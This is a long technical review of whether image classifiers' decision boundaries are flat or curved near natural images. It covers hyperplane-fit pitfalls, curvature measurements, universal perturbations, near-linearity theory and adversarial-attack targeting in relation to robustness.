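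Such a perfect fit can still predict well. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that double descent and benign overfitting both occur in purely linear models. In double descent, prediction error peaks where the number of points is close to the number of parameters and falls on either side. In benign overfitting, a model that fits its noisy training data exactly still predicts new data well. An unpenalised fit to roughly 3,000 boundary points on CIFAR-10 would be near the peak, where a small change in sample size can change the score a lot.

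Scoring on held-out points guards against inflated predicted R², but a flat boundary can still score low when there are fewer points than directions. Suppose the boundary is exactly flat and the points vary equally in all 3,071 directions of z. A fit to a thousand points can determine the slopes only in the roughly one thousand directions they span, and the smallest-b solution sets the slope to zero in all the others. It captures about a third of the variation in s, so the predicted R² would be about 0.33. Natural images vary mostly in a few hundred directions, so the score would usually drop less, but it is hard to know how much less without a test on a boundary whose shape is known.

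The penalty also biases the fit towards a normal vector along u. As λ grows, b shrinks towards zero and the normal vector u − b turns towards u, so a boundary steeply tilted relative to u scores worse than an equally flat one with less tilt. Choosing λ to maximise predicted R² on the same points also makes the score slightly too high. It is safer to choose λ within each training portion and use the left-out points only for scoring.

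The alternative to a penalty is to reduce the number of dimensions, for instance by running an ordinary regression on the first 200 principal components of z. This makes the leverages small, but it treats variation in the discarded directions as noise, which may be a serious loss for adversarial examples. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) analyses two-layer networks trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. It proves that, for networks with smooth units and a trained first layer, the gradient's component perpendicular to the subspace is very likely to exceed a fixed size. Earlier work had found adversarial perturbations in those perpendicular directions. If boundary points differ from clean images mainly in those directions, projecting them onto the principal components of the clean images removes most of the perturbation, and the regression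 is in effect run on clean images.

Yao saw an approximately linear border on a two-dimensional map of cats and dogs, but reducing a feature space to two dimensions discards far more information. Yao did not use the standard method for converting map positions back into feature vectors because its approximation errors were too large.

### The same curve at two scales

Even with unlimited points and a single coordinate, R² does not measure how much a boundary bends. Take the curve s = 0.5z + 0.25z² again, and suppose that z is spread uniformly between −a and a. The straight part, 0.5z, has variance a²/12. The bend, 0.25z², has variance a⁴/180. The two parts are uncorrelated because the range is symmetric about zero, so the best line captures all of the straight part and none of the bend:

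R² = (a²/12)/(a²/12 + a⁴/180) = 1/(1 + a²/15).

On the interval from −1 to 1, R² is 15/16, or about 0.94. On the interval from −4 to 4, it is 15/31, or about 0.48. With many sampled points, predicted R² is nearly equal to these values. An analyst who saw only the scores might call the first boundary nearly flat and the second strongly curved, although they are the same curve.

This affects comparisons between standard and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images, so attacks need larger perturbations to reach it, and the resulting points tend to be more widely scattered. If the two boundaries bend equally, the adversarially trained network will therefore get the lower score. The size of the effect depends on the direction. The perturbations add little to the spread in directions where the images themselves differ a lot, but may account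 for most of it where the images hardly differ.

Plotting R² against the width of the sample is more informative than reporting a single score. R² falls as the sample widens on the curve above, but it rises for a boundary that is flat apart from small bumps of constant size, because the variation from the tilt grows while the variation from the bumps stays the same.

### Low scores for flat boundaries

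R² compares the errors with the variation in s, so it is unreliable when s barely varies. If the boundary is flat and perpendicular to u, then s is the same at every boundary point, SST is zero and R² is undefined. In practice, bisection tolerance and small bumps leave a little variation that z can't predict, so the score is around zero or below.

Suppose that the bumps have a standard deviation of 0.05 along u, and that the boundary tilts along one direction of z, in which the points have a standard deviation of 1. For the same bumps, R² is 0.9975 if the slope is 1, 0.5 if it is 0.05, and 0 if it is 0.

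The direction of the attacks is therefore a risky choice for u. *Persistent Classification* (2024) found that lines from test images to adversarial examples cross decision boundaries closer to a right angle than lines between test images do. If the attacks were all perpendicular to a flat boundary, their average direction would be the u that leaves no variance for the fit to explain. Choosing an oblique u avoids this, but the score then depends partly on the tilt we chose.

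*Persistent Classification* takes the differences between one boundary point and other samples that attacks have moved to the boundary, and applies singular value decomposition to them. This finds the directions in which the differences vary most and least, without singling out a direction in advance. If the boundary is flat, the differences don't vary at all along its normal. But they may also vary very little in other directions because the images themselves do, which has nothing to do with the network.

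### High scores from correlated pixels

Small perturbations cause the opposite error. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* notes that, according to several earlier papers, if adversarial examples lie close to the images, the decision boundary must too. In a standard network, a boundary point is then almost identical to the clean image from which the attack started. Regressing s on z amounts to predicting one property of a photograph from the rest of it, which is easy because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. For example, if u picks out a single pixel, the pixels around it predict its value well without any classifier.

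Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that s has a standard deviation of 2 across clean images and that a linear regression predicts it with an R² of 0.98. The unexplained variance is then 0.08. If perturbations shift the errors at random by about 0.1, as if the boundary were so irregular that no rule could predict the shifts, the unexplained variance rises to 0.09 and R² falls only to 0.978. R² would therefore be at least about 0.978 for any network whose boundary lies this close to the images, whether or not the boundary is flat.

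The error itself gives the problem away. A variance of 0.09 means a typical error of 0.3, three times the size of the perturbations. The hyperplane "explains" 98% of the variation and is still useless for predicting where an attack will cross the boundary. Now suppose another network's boundary is a distance of 1 from the images, and its fit has an R² of only 0.95 with the same spread in s. The typical error is then 0.45, less than half the distance to the boundary. This lower score comes with a better description of the boundary. (Both comparisons assume small slopes, so that errors along u are close to perpendicular distances.)

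### Controls

The most basic control is to run the same regression on the clean images, with the same u, the same penalty and the same images left out each time. If the clean images score as high as the boundary points, the score is not evidence about the boundary. A higher score on boundary points is more interesting, but the difference between two scores near 1 is hard to interpret, so we also need errors in absolute units.

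Each left-out error should be converted to perpendicular distance and divided by the distance from the clean image to its boundary point. A typical ratio near 1 means the hyperplane misses the boundary by about the full length of the attack, while a ratio of 0.1 means it misses by about a tenth of that length. Unlike R², this ratio does not improve just because the photographs are more varied.

We can also judge the errors by comparing the shared hyperplane with a separate linear prediction for each image. If the logits were exactly linear around x, the distance to the boundary with class j would be the logit gap g(x) divided by the length of its gradient. Melamed and colleagues use this ratio to decide which classes to attack. They take the 100 classes with the highest logits, rank them by predicted distance and attack the nearest nine. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks and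 five robust ImageNet networks, this attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on all but one of the networks it also succeeded on a few more. For one of those extra ImageNet images, the successful attack targeted the class with the 52nd-highest logit. The attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, but it used about a fifth of the computation in the worst case, so the linear prediction is a useful guide to which boundaries are near. If the linear prediction gives accurate distances for each image and the shared hyperplane doesn't, the boundary may be nearly flat around every image while its orientation changes from one image to the next.

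The gradient provides another check. At a boundary point, ∇g is perpendicular to the boundary, so if the fitted hyperplane describes the boundary, its normal vector u − b should be nearly parallel to ∇g at points left out of the fit. This need not hold for a hyperplane that fits well only because pixels are correlated.

It also helps to run the whole procedure on a classifier whose boundary is known, such as a linear softmax classifier trained on the same images. Its pairwise boundaries are exact pieces of hyperplanes, which *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) calls effective decision boundaries. Errors beyond rounding can come only from the fitting method, from too few points, or from mistakes such as keeping points where a third class wins. If this classifier scores 0.8 with 2,000 points and a certain penalty, a deep network's score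 of 0.8 with the same settings is no evidence of curvature. Running the procedure on a classifier with a spherical boundary shows how much curvature it can detect for points with the same spread.

To match the spread, both networks should start from the same images, and the comparison should use points from the same region of z with a similar spread in each of the main directions. Points can safely be selected by their z values, but selecting them by s would distort the slopes, since s is what the regression predicts. If the two sets of points barely overlap, a fair comparison may be impossible, and the error-to-distance ratio is then the better measure.

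Another weakness of leave-one-out prediction is that nearly every left-out cat has other cats nearby in the fit. A harder test is to fit the hyperplane to boundary points that started from cats and predict those that started from dogs. On the curve from the worked example, a line fitted to either half predicts the other badly, even though each half is fairly straight. The best line has a slope of −0.5 and an R² of 0.79 between −4 and 0, but a slope of 1.5 and an R² of 0.97 between 0 and 4.

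A single class pair and a single sample are also a weak basis for a general claim. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) illustrates how unstable geometric measurements can be. It constructs surfaces of same-class images across loops that run through four images of a class, and uses mesh size to measure difficulty. On CIFAR, the hardest loop in a typical class needed a mesh about thirty times as large as the easiest one did with one random seed, and about forty times as large with another. On ImageNet, changing the order of the same four images changed whether the initial surface was good enough in about one class in five. The paper concludes that an aggregate statistic describes the sampling protocol as much as the region. A convincing study would report the fit for each of CIFAR-10's 45 class pairs, with several independently trained networks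 of each kind.

### Published measurements

Literature searches have found no published predicted R² scores for hyperplane fits to pairwise decision boundaries, for either standard or adversarially trained networks. There is therefore no known comparison of the two kinds of network using this method, though several published measurements are similar enough to be mistaken for one.

Karimi and colleagues sample the boundary in the most similar way, but they measure complexity by counting how often the predicted class changes along a line between two boundary points. This count is a poor measure of flatness. If the boundary is a sphere, the line runs through the inside, so the class never changes. If the boundary is exactly flat, the whole line lies in it, so rounding errors decide the class at each step.

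Guan and Loew apply principal component analysis to boundary points, which is closer to a hyperplane fit. They compute how the variance of the points divides among the components and take the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction. They got these results for three networks that classify photographs of cats and dogs, from 6,000 small groups of 16 boundary points per network:

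| Network | Test accuracy | Mean complexity score | Median complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers, one dense layer | 73.0% | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| One convolutional layer, three dense layers | 62.6% | 0.877 | 0.889 |
| One dense layer | 58.3% | 0.887 | 0.897 |

The more accurate networks had lower scores, as Guan and Loew had predicted. However, the photographs have 67,500 colour values each, and any 16 points in a space that large lie on a common hyperplane. Even with enough points, the score would not measure flatness. In 30 dimensions, a flat boundary sampled evenly in all 29 of its directions would score log 29/log 30, or 0.99, almost the maximum. Guan and Loew intended the score only for ranking networks trained on the same data, and they call it meaningless for a single network.

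*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports R² for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its regressions relate the distances at which attacks find adversarial examples to the exact distances to the decision boundary. A high R² means that the attack distances reliably predict the exact ones, which is possible with a boundary of any shape.

Melamed and colleagues measured the function instead of the boundary. They followed the logits of adversarially trained networks from clean images to adversarial examples and compared them with the linear approximation at the clean image. The two were similar, though less so for an image that was hard to attack. Melamed and colleagues didn't test standard networks this way, so their result can't show whether adversarially trained networks differ from standard ones.

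### What the possible results would mean

Suppose someone runs the fit on a standard and an adversarially trained network, with the controls above. There are four broad outcomes.

| Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Meaning for the linearity hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit | Poor fit | Supports a link between flat boundaries and vulnerability |
| Good fit | Good fit | Flatness may contribute to vulnerability, but it doesn't explain why one network is more robust |
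| Poor fit | Good fit | Counts against a shared flat boundary as the cause of vulnerability |
| Poor fit | Poor fit | Rules out a single hyperplane for the class pair, but leaves local linearity open |

Under a strong version of the linearity hypothesis, we would expect a hyperplane to fit the standard network's boundary well and the adversarially trained network's boundary poorly. But the uncontrolled test tends to produce this result whether or not the hypothesis is true. The standard network's boundary points are nearly clean images, so correlated pixels raise its score. The adversarially trained network's boundary is farther from the clean images, which spreads its points out and lowers its score. Both errors favour the hypothesis, so a pair of raw scores such as 0.99 and 0.90 would be weak evidence for it, even if both came from held-out points.

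Existing work doesn't settle which outcome to expect. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022) finds that robust models learn more complex boundaries than non-robust ones, measured by the number of linear segments. But *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes adversarial training as making the boundary more linear near natural inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* finds that robustly trained networks behave more linearly, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports local linearity errors about a hundred times smaller in two robust ImageNet models than in a standard one. These findings are compatible if adversarial training straightens the boundary around each image but adds turns between images. A hyperplane would then fit poorly across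 the whole class pair but well in small neighbourhoods.

A poor fit for the standard network would weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' account of transfer. It would not affect their basic argument for the linearity hypothesis, which is about the neighbourhood of a single image.

A good fit would not confirm the hypothesis either, because flat boundaries don't make a classifier vulnerable by themselves. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) argues that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples on some classes of images. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) offers a rival explanation that also works with flat boundaries: networks are vulnerable because they base their decisions on a small subset of the available features, so an attacker has to change only those. It derives this for both linear and non-linear networks. To tell these explanations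 apart, we would need to know how far the hyperplane lies from the images and which features its normal vector depends on, and R² measures neither.

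## How flat the boundary is near natural images

A hyperplane fit gives a single score to the boundary between two classes. We can also measure how sharply the boundary bends at the point where an attack on a photograph would cross it. Researchers who did this for several standard networks found that the boundary is almost flat in most directions but clearly curved in a few.

### Curvature at a boundary point

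Let z be a boundary point between classes i and j, and let g = fᵢ − fⱼ be the logit gap. The gradient ∇g(z) is perpendicular to the boundary, and all directions at right angles to it lie in the tangent plane. Suppose we move from z a distance t along a tangent direction v of length 1. The gap changes from zero to about ½t²·vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g at z. To get back to the boundary, we have to move along the gradient, which changes g by ‖∇g(z)‖₂ per unit of distance. The boundary has therefore departed from the tangent plane by about ½κt², where

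κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇g(z)‖₂.

κ is the curvature of the boundary at z in direction v. A sphere of radius 100 has curvature of magnitude 1/100 in every direction. Multiplying all logits by 10 changes neither the boundary nor κ, because H and ∇g both grow tenfold.

The sign of κ depends on which logit we subtract from the other. In the studies below, κ is positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away.

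In an input space of 3,072 dimensions, the boundary has 3,071 independent tangent directions at each point. We can choose them at right angles to one another so that their curvatures determine the curvature in every other tangent direction. These principal directions and their principal curvatures come from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H restricted to the tangent plane. The curvature in a random tangent direction is, on average, the mean of the principal curvatures. If 50 of them were 1 and the other 3,021 were 0, that mean would be about 0.016, so a test with a few random directions would easily miss the bends.

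Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, point out that the boundary of a network of rectified linear units has zero or undefined curvature everywhere, because it consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. They compute curvature numerically, which amounts to replacing the kinked boundary with a smooth approximation. The result depends on the step size, since a step that stays inside one linear region always gives zero. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) uses the angle between neighbouring pieces instead of curvature.

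An earlier definition of curvature, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), is less local. Each point on the boundary has a radius, that of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side. The curvature is the inverse of the smallest such radius, so a single sharp fold anywhere would give the whole boundary a high curvature.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

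Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured principal curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and Network in Network (NiN). For each of 1,000 validation images, they searched for the shortest change that alters the prediction and computed the curvatures at the boundary point it reaches. In both networks, the large majority of the principal curvatures were close to zero. The rest were clearly positive or negative, skewed toward negative values.

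They then tested whether different images share the same curved directions. They collected the most curved directions at boundary points near 100 training images and used singular value decomposition to find what these directions had in common. At boundary points near 1,000 other images, LeNet's boundary was several times as curved along the leading shared directions as along random ones. The leading directions look like small striped patches when drawn as pictures.

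The first 200 shared directions span a subspace S. Fawzi and colleagues projected several kinds of vector onto S and compared the length of the projection with the length of the whole vector:

| Vector | Share of length in S, LeNet | Share of length in S, NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Spatial gradient of an image (roughly what a small shift changes) | 0.22 | 0.24 |

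The value for random noise matches chance, √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.25. Adversarial perturbations lie in S far more than chance would predict, and differences between photographs lie in it far less. Photographs therefore vary mainly along directions in which the boundary is flat, so a hyperplane fit could score well despite the bends.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied the shape of whole class regions in CaffeNet, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class and looked for a path between them that stays inside the class's region. Their algorithm starts with a straight line. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the midpoint back inside by the smallest change that works, then repeats this on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example,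 and a photograph and altered random noise. The algorithm always found a path, and the paths were on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line.

The classification regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two images from one region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually left it. The regions of a linear classifier are always convex, so these networks are far from linear over the distances between photographs. But we can't infer from non-convexity alone which pairwise boundary bends, if any, since flat boundaries with two different classes can meet at an inward corner.

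The preprint of the same study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), uses the bias towards negative curvature to detect perturbed images. On average, the boundary bends away from a natural image. If an attack pushes the image just across the boundary, the image faces the same surface from the other side, so the average curvature changes sign. This sign correctly identified 94% to 97% of clean images and 93% to 96% of perturbed ones on the two CIFAR-10 networks. On three ImageNet networks, a related test also recovered the original class of 74% to 92% of the perturbed images. Detection got worse when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long, as we would expect, because the test depends on the image being close to the boundary. The attack they used, DeepFool, is not designed to evade such a detector.

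### Vulnerability and the curved directions

In the simple linear account, an image lies near a hyperplane with normal vector w, and an attack succeeds by moving the image along w, so curvature plays no part. Fawzi and colleagues argue instead that the network is most vulnerable in the directions in which the boundary is curved. As evidence, they cite the projections in the table and a noise test in which LeNet misclassified many more images with noise in S than with noise of the same length at right angles to S.

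Attack directions gathered from many images spread out over the curved subspace, even though the shortest attack meets the boundary at a right angle and curvature concerns directions along the boundary. This happens because curvature also measures how fast the normal turns. Moving a distance t along a principal direction v with curvature κ tilts the normal by about κt radians, towards v or away from it. The normals at different boundary points therefore differ mainly by vectors in the curved directions, and the shortest attacks follow these normals.

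This geometry makes the overlap less surprising, but it does not mean that curvature makes any single image easier to fool. The noise test doesn't settle that question either, because noise in S could be more effective than other noise even without local curvature. Suppose LeNet's boundary were perfectly flat around every image, with a normal that has 0.64 of its length in S. Noise of length L in the 200 dimensions of S would typically move an image about 0.64L/√200, or 0.045L, towards or away from the boundary. Noise of the same length in the other 2,872 dimensions would move it only about 0.77L/√2,872, or 0.014L, so noise in S would be about three times as effective.

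The shares of length also need to be squared before they are added. For LeNet, the part of a typical adversarial perturbation inside S has 0.64 of the total length, which is 0.64² = 0.41 of the squared length, so 59% of the squared length still lies outside S. The measurements are evidence against a single w for all images, because a single w would make the normals the same everywhere. They don't show whether a different w for each image describes the path of a short attack well enough.

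### Class scores along the curved directions

Jetley and colleagues extended this analysis by tracking the class scores (logits) along the curved directions. For a target class j, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and used DeepFool to move each to the boundary with j. They averaged the second-derivative matrices over these boundary points. The eigenvectors of the average are fixed directions in image space, which they ranked from most positively to most negatively curved.

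They added multiples of each direction to many images and plotted the scores. The score of class j rose along strongly positive directions until it overtook all others, while images of class j were no longer classified as j when moved far enough along strongly negative ones. On the CIFAR-10 version of NiN, for example, adding one pattern of scattered streaks changed the prediction from bird to frog, and so did subtracting it. The scores barely changed over a wide range along the flattest directions.

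Adding and subtracting a pattern both worked, which is evidence against linearity over these ranges, since a linear score that rises when we add a pattern must fall when we subtract it. Most of the curves were roughly symmetric about zero. Jetley and colleagues attribute this to contrast in nature coming in both signs, since a black bird and a white bird against the same blue sky are both birds. MNIST digits always have the same contrast, and networks trained on them did not always show the symmetry. The curves for different images also differed mainly by a vertical shift, so the effect of a direction depends little on the rest of the picture.

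A second experiment tested which directions the networks use for classification. Jetley and colleagues projected the images onto a limited number of directions per class and measured accuracy on the results. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the classification, and it hardly mattered whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions were much less useful. When the researchers restricted DeepFool to a chosen subspace, it found small perturbations only if the subspace contained directions that the network used to classify.

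They conclude that the directions networks rely on for accuracy also make them vulnerable. This fits with the small overlap between S and the differences between photographs. If two photographs are 15 apart, for example, their difference has a length of only about 1.5 within S, which is less than the 1.74 that the CIFAR-10 budget allows. A small change can therefore fool a network that classifies images by their components in S.

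Jetley and colleagues predicted that removing some of these directions would lower accuracy without making the network safe from adversarial perturbations. They tested this by shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Shrinking them to 200 pixels a side lowered accuracy from 57.75% to 55.80%, and perturbations made for the original network changed 32.75% of predictions instead of all of them. Multiplying the perturbations by five raised this to 94.35%, with their norm still about 1% of the images' norm.

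Jetley and colleagues studied standard networks and allowed that a fundamental change in training or architecture might weaken the link between accuracy and vulnerability. Training can weaken it considerably, since the adversarially trained networks at the top of RobustBench combine high clean accuracy with much greater robustness than standard networks.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters a network's prediction on most images. It is harder to explain than an ordinary adversarial example because the attacker can't adapt it to each image. One possible explanation is that many images share directions in which a small change crosses the decision boundary. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) develops this explanation for both flat and curved boundaries.

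In the flat version, the boundary near each image is a hyperplane at distance 1, and the normals for all images lie close to a subspace of dimension m (9 for a linear classifier with ten classes). A random vector in this subspace has about 1/√m of its length along each normal, so a length on the order of √m is enough to cross most of the boundaries. Random noise in the whole space needs a length on the order of √d, where d is the number of inputs. However, a vector that pushes some images across a flat boundary pushes others away from it, so the theorem guarantees only that, for most images, either adding or subtracting the vector crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the normals of deep networks span too many dimensions for this version to explain how small universal perturbations are.

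The curved version avoids the problem of sign. Take a cross-section in which the boundary bends around the image as a circle of radius R, with the image inside the circle at distance 1 from the boundary. A sideways step, parallel to the boundary at its nearest point, would never reach a flat boundary, but it reaches the circle after √(2R − 1), or about 10 if R is 50, whether we step left or right. If many images share directions in which the boundary bends towards them, the same sideways step takes all of them across. The theorem for this version shows that random vectors from the subspace of shared directions are universal perturbations, and that they can be shorter when the curvature is greater.

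To test this on LeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the most positively curved directions from 100 images and drew random vectors from the subspace they span. Each vector was a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. When the subspace had few dimensions, these vectors changed the prediction on nearly 85% of validation images. An existing search algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. The curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN also overlapped, which would explain why a universal perturbation made for one network often works on another.

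Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that large curvature, rather than flatness or linearity, causes the vulnerability to universal perturbations. The experiment supports this, but universal perturbations are much longer than those made for a single image, so curvature that is negligible for ordinary adversarial examples can be decisive for universal ones. If random noise needs to be about √3,072, or 55, times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, then a universal perturbation a fifth as long as the noise is still 11 times as long as the shortest one. In the example with R = 50, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by only 0.01 over a sideways distance of 1. Over a distance of 10, it departs by about 1, which equals the image's distance from the boundary.

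### Three distance scales

Whether a network is nearly linear depends on how far we move from the image. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) distinguish three scales of distance in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their inputs have length √d, about 55 for d = 3,072.

| Scale | Length of the change | Random network of rectified linear units |
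|---|---|---|
| Microscopic | Far below 1 | The gradient can jump abruptly when a unit switches on or off |
| Mesoscopic | Far below √d | The gradient stays nearly constant, so the function is nearly linear |
| Macroscopic | Comparable to √d | The function may be very complicated |

Adversarial examples appear at a distance of about 1, which belongs to the mesoscopic scale. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer of k units and random weights,

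f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗψ(wₗ·x),

where each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random, each wₗ is a random vector of length about 1, and ψ is the response of a unit. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

The proof has three parts. First, f(x) is of order 1, because the k terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Second, the gradient's length is also of order 1. If f were linear, a step with length of order 1 against the gradient (or along it, if f(x) is negative) would flip the sign of f. Third, the gradient hardly changes during the step. For smooth units, the second derivative in any direction is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so a step of length 1 changes the gradient by roughly 1/55, or 2%, when d is 3,072. Rectified linear units have no useful second derivatives, so the proof for them relies on counting how many units can switch on or off during the step.

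For rectified linear units, the fixed direction Σaₗwₗ works for every input, though the attacker must choose its sign according to the predicted class. About half the units are active at any given input, so the gradient is proportional to the sum of about half the terms aₗwₗ and makes an angle of about 45° with the full sum. Nearly linear networks can therefore also have a universal direction like the one the flat version describes.

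*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar result for any fixed number of layers, with constants that get worse as depth increases. If depth instead grows fast enough with d, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. This result and the earlier one both exclude extremely wide networks. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removes this restriction by showing only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in the whole neighbourhood. Near-linearity along the gradient is enough for a one-step attack to work.

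### Choosing targets by linear distance

MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), an attack by Melamed and colleagues, uses the same idea to choose which classes to target. It ranks classes by the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary with each class. Suppose one class trails the predicted class by 2 and the gap shrinks by 1 per unit of distance, while another trails by 5 and the gap shrinks by 4 per unit. The first is 2 units away and the second only 1.25, although the network gives the second a much lower score. AutoAttack's targeted attacks rank classes by score alone, so they would try the first class before the second.

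MALT's main advantage is speed. In timed runs, it was 4.9 to 5.2 times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet networks and 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100 networks. The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack fools the networks on more of those images early and can skip its later stages for them. Ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the 100 with the highest logits left a leading network's robust accuracy unchanged at 59.84%.

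MALT's success shows that the linear estimate ranks the classes usefully, which is a weaker property than near-linearity. The ranking would be the same if every estimated distance were half the true one. Melamed and colleagues therefore also measured how much the gradient changes, relative to its original length, between a clean image and points up to the edge of the benchmark budget, again in adversarially trained networks. The change was very small in random directions and larger in adversarial ones. Its average was about the same for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. They take this lack of growth as a sign that near-linearity holds in high dimensions. But a fixed limit per value allows perturbations whose Euclidean length grows in proportion to √d. The maximum length rises from 1.74 on CIFAR-100 to 6.1 on ImageNet, even though the limit per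 value on ImageNet is half as large. The proofs cover perturbations that become short relative to √d, so this comparison doesn't really test their results.

### From random weights to trained networks

The main gap in the theory is that it covers only networks with random weights, which classify no better than chance. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

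*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay very close to their random starting values, a regime called lazy training. In this regime, perturbations of about 1/√d of the input's length (up to logarithmic factors) produce an error rate of at least 90%, whatever the training method. This includes adversarial training, so a network that it has made robust must have left the regime. In the paper's experiments, robust accuracy rose as the weights were allowed to move further from their starting values. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022), a theoretical study, also finds that lazy training can worsen robustness, because the random starting weights remain in the final network.

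The proof is about very high dimensions. Wang and colleagues require a width of at least d^2.4 and at most e^(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If we set these constants to 1, the limits for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) are about 230 million and 960, so no width qualifies. Some width qualifies only once d reaches about three million. The evidence at the size of CIFAR-10 comes from experiments rather than the theorem. Bubeck and colleagues could flip the output of every random one-layer network they tried once d and k were above 50.

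Melamed and colleagues' theorem for data in a low-dimensional subspace allows the weights to move further, but only in some directions. Each training update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace too. The parts of the weights at right angles to the subspace keep their random starting values, so the random-weight argument still works for perturbations in those directions. The theorem gives no guarantee for directions in which the data vary. It also requires that the slope of the units never get close to zero, which excludes ordinary rectified linear units.

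The most direct measurements of trained networks are in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, November 2026), which studied image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The researchers increased the perturbation to an image until the actual change in the features differed by more than about 10%, in size or direction, from the change predicted from the derivatives at the image. They give the size of the perturbation at that point in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. In seven trained encoders, tested on 1,000 ImageNet images, the median size along random directions was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels changes it by about 0.29 grey levels.

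The linear range was even shorter along the direction each encoder was most sensitive to. For at least 90% of images it ended before 0.1 grey levels, and in four encoders the median range was at or below 0.0066, the smallest distance tested. Beyond the linear range, the features changed less than the derivatives predicted.

Training shortened the range, in some cases by a large factor. These are the median distances along random directions for three supervised encoders, in grey levels:

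| Encoder | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 |

An untrained ConvNeXt-T is nearly linear well beyond the usual ImageNet perturbation limit of four grey levels, as we would expect from the theory of random weights. After training, its linear range is about 110 times shorter, so proofs about random weights are a poor guide to how far a trained network stays linear.

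The DeepFool perturbations that Jetley and colleagues made for AlexNet had an average length equivalent to about 0.16 grey levels. This is similar to the linear range of the trained supervised encoders in random directions, but well beyond their range in the most sensitive direction. The comparison is rough because AlexNet is a different network, but it suggests that even very short attacks on standard networks often move an image beyond the range where the derivatives at that image give accurate predictions.

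An attack doesn't need predictions accurate to within 10%. If the features move half as far as predicted but in roughly the right direction, a somewhat longer step may still cross the boundary. With a tolerance of 50%, the median distances along random directions rise to between 0.17 and 1.23 grey levels. Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured the features, not the boundary, and a highly nonlinear function can still have a flat boundary.

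## Exact computations along lines through input space

Two studies from 2019 reject linearity more firmly than the curvature measurements do. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) computed the boundary point closest to each image and concluded that a hyperplane could not approximate the boundary. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) split lines through input space into the linear regions they cross and concluded that the linearity hypothesis rests on a false assumption. Both methods are exact up to numerical tolerance, but the conclusions go further than the computations support. The boundary may still be nearly flat, and the network may still be nearly linear over the length of an attack.

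### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call any point on the decision boundary a flip point. To find the flip point closest to an input x, they solve an optimisation problem over candidate points p:

minimise ‖p − x‖₂ subject to sᵢ(p) = sⱼ(p) and sₖ(p) ≤ sᵢ(p) for every other class k,

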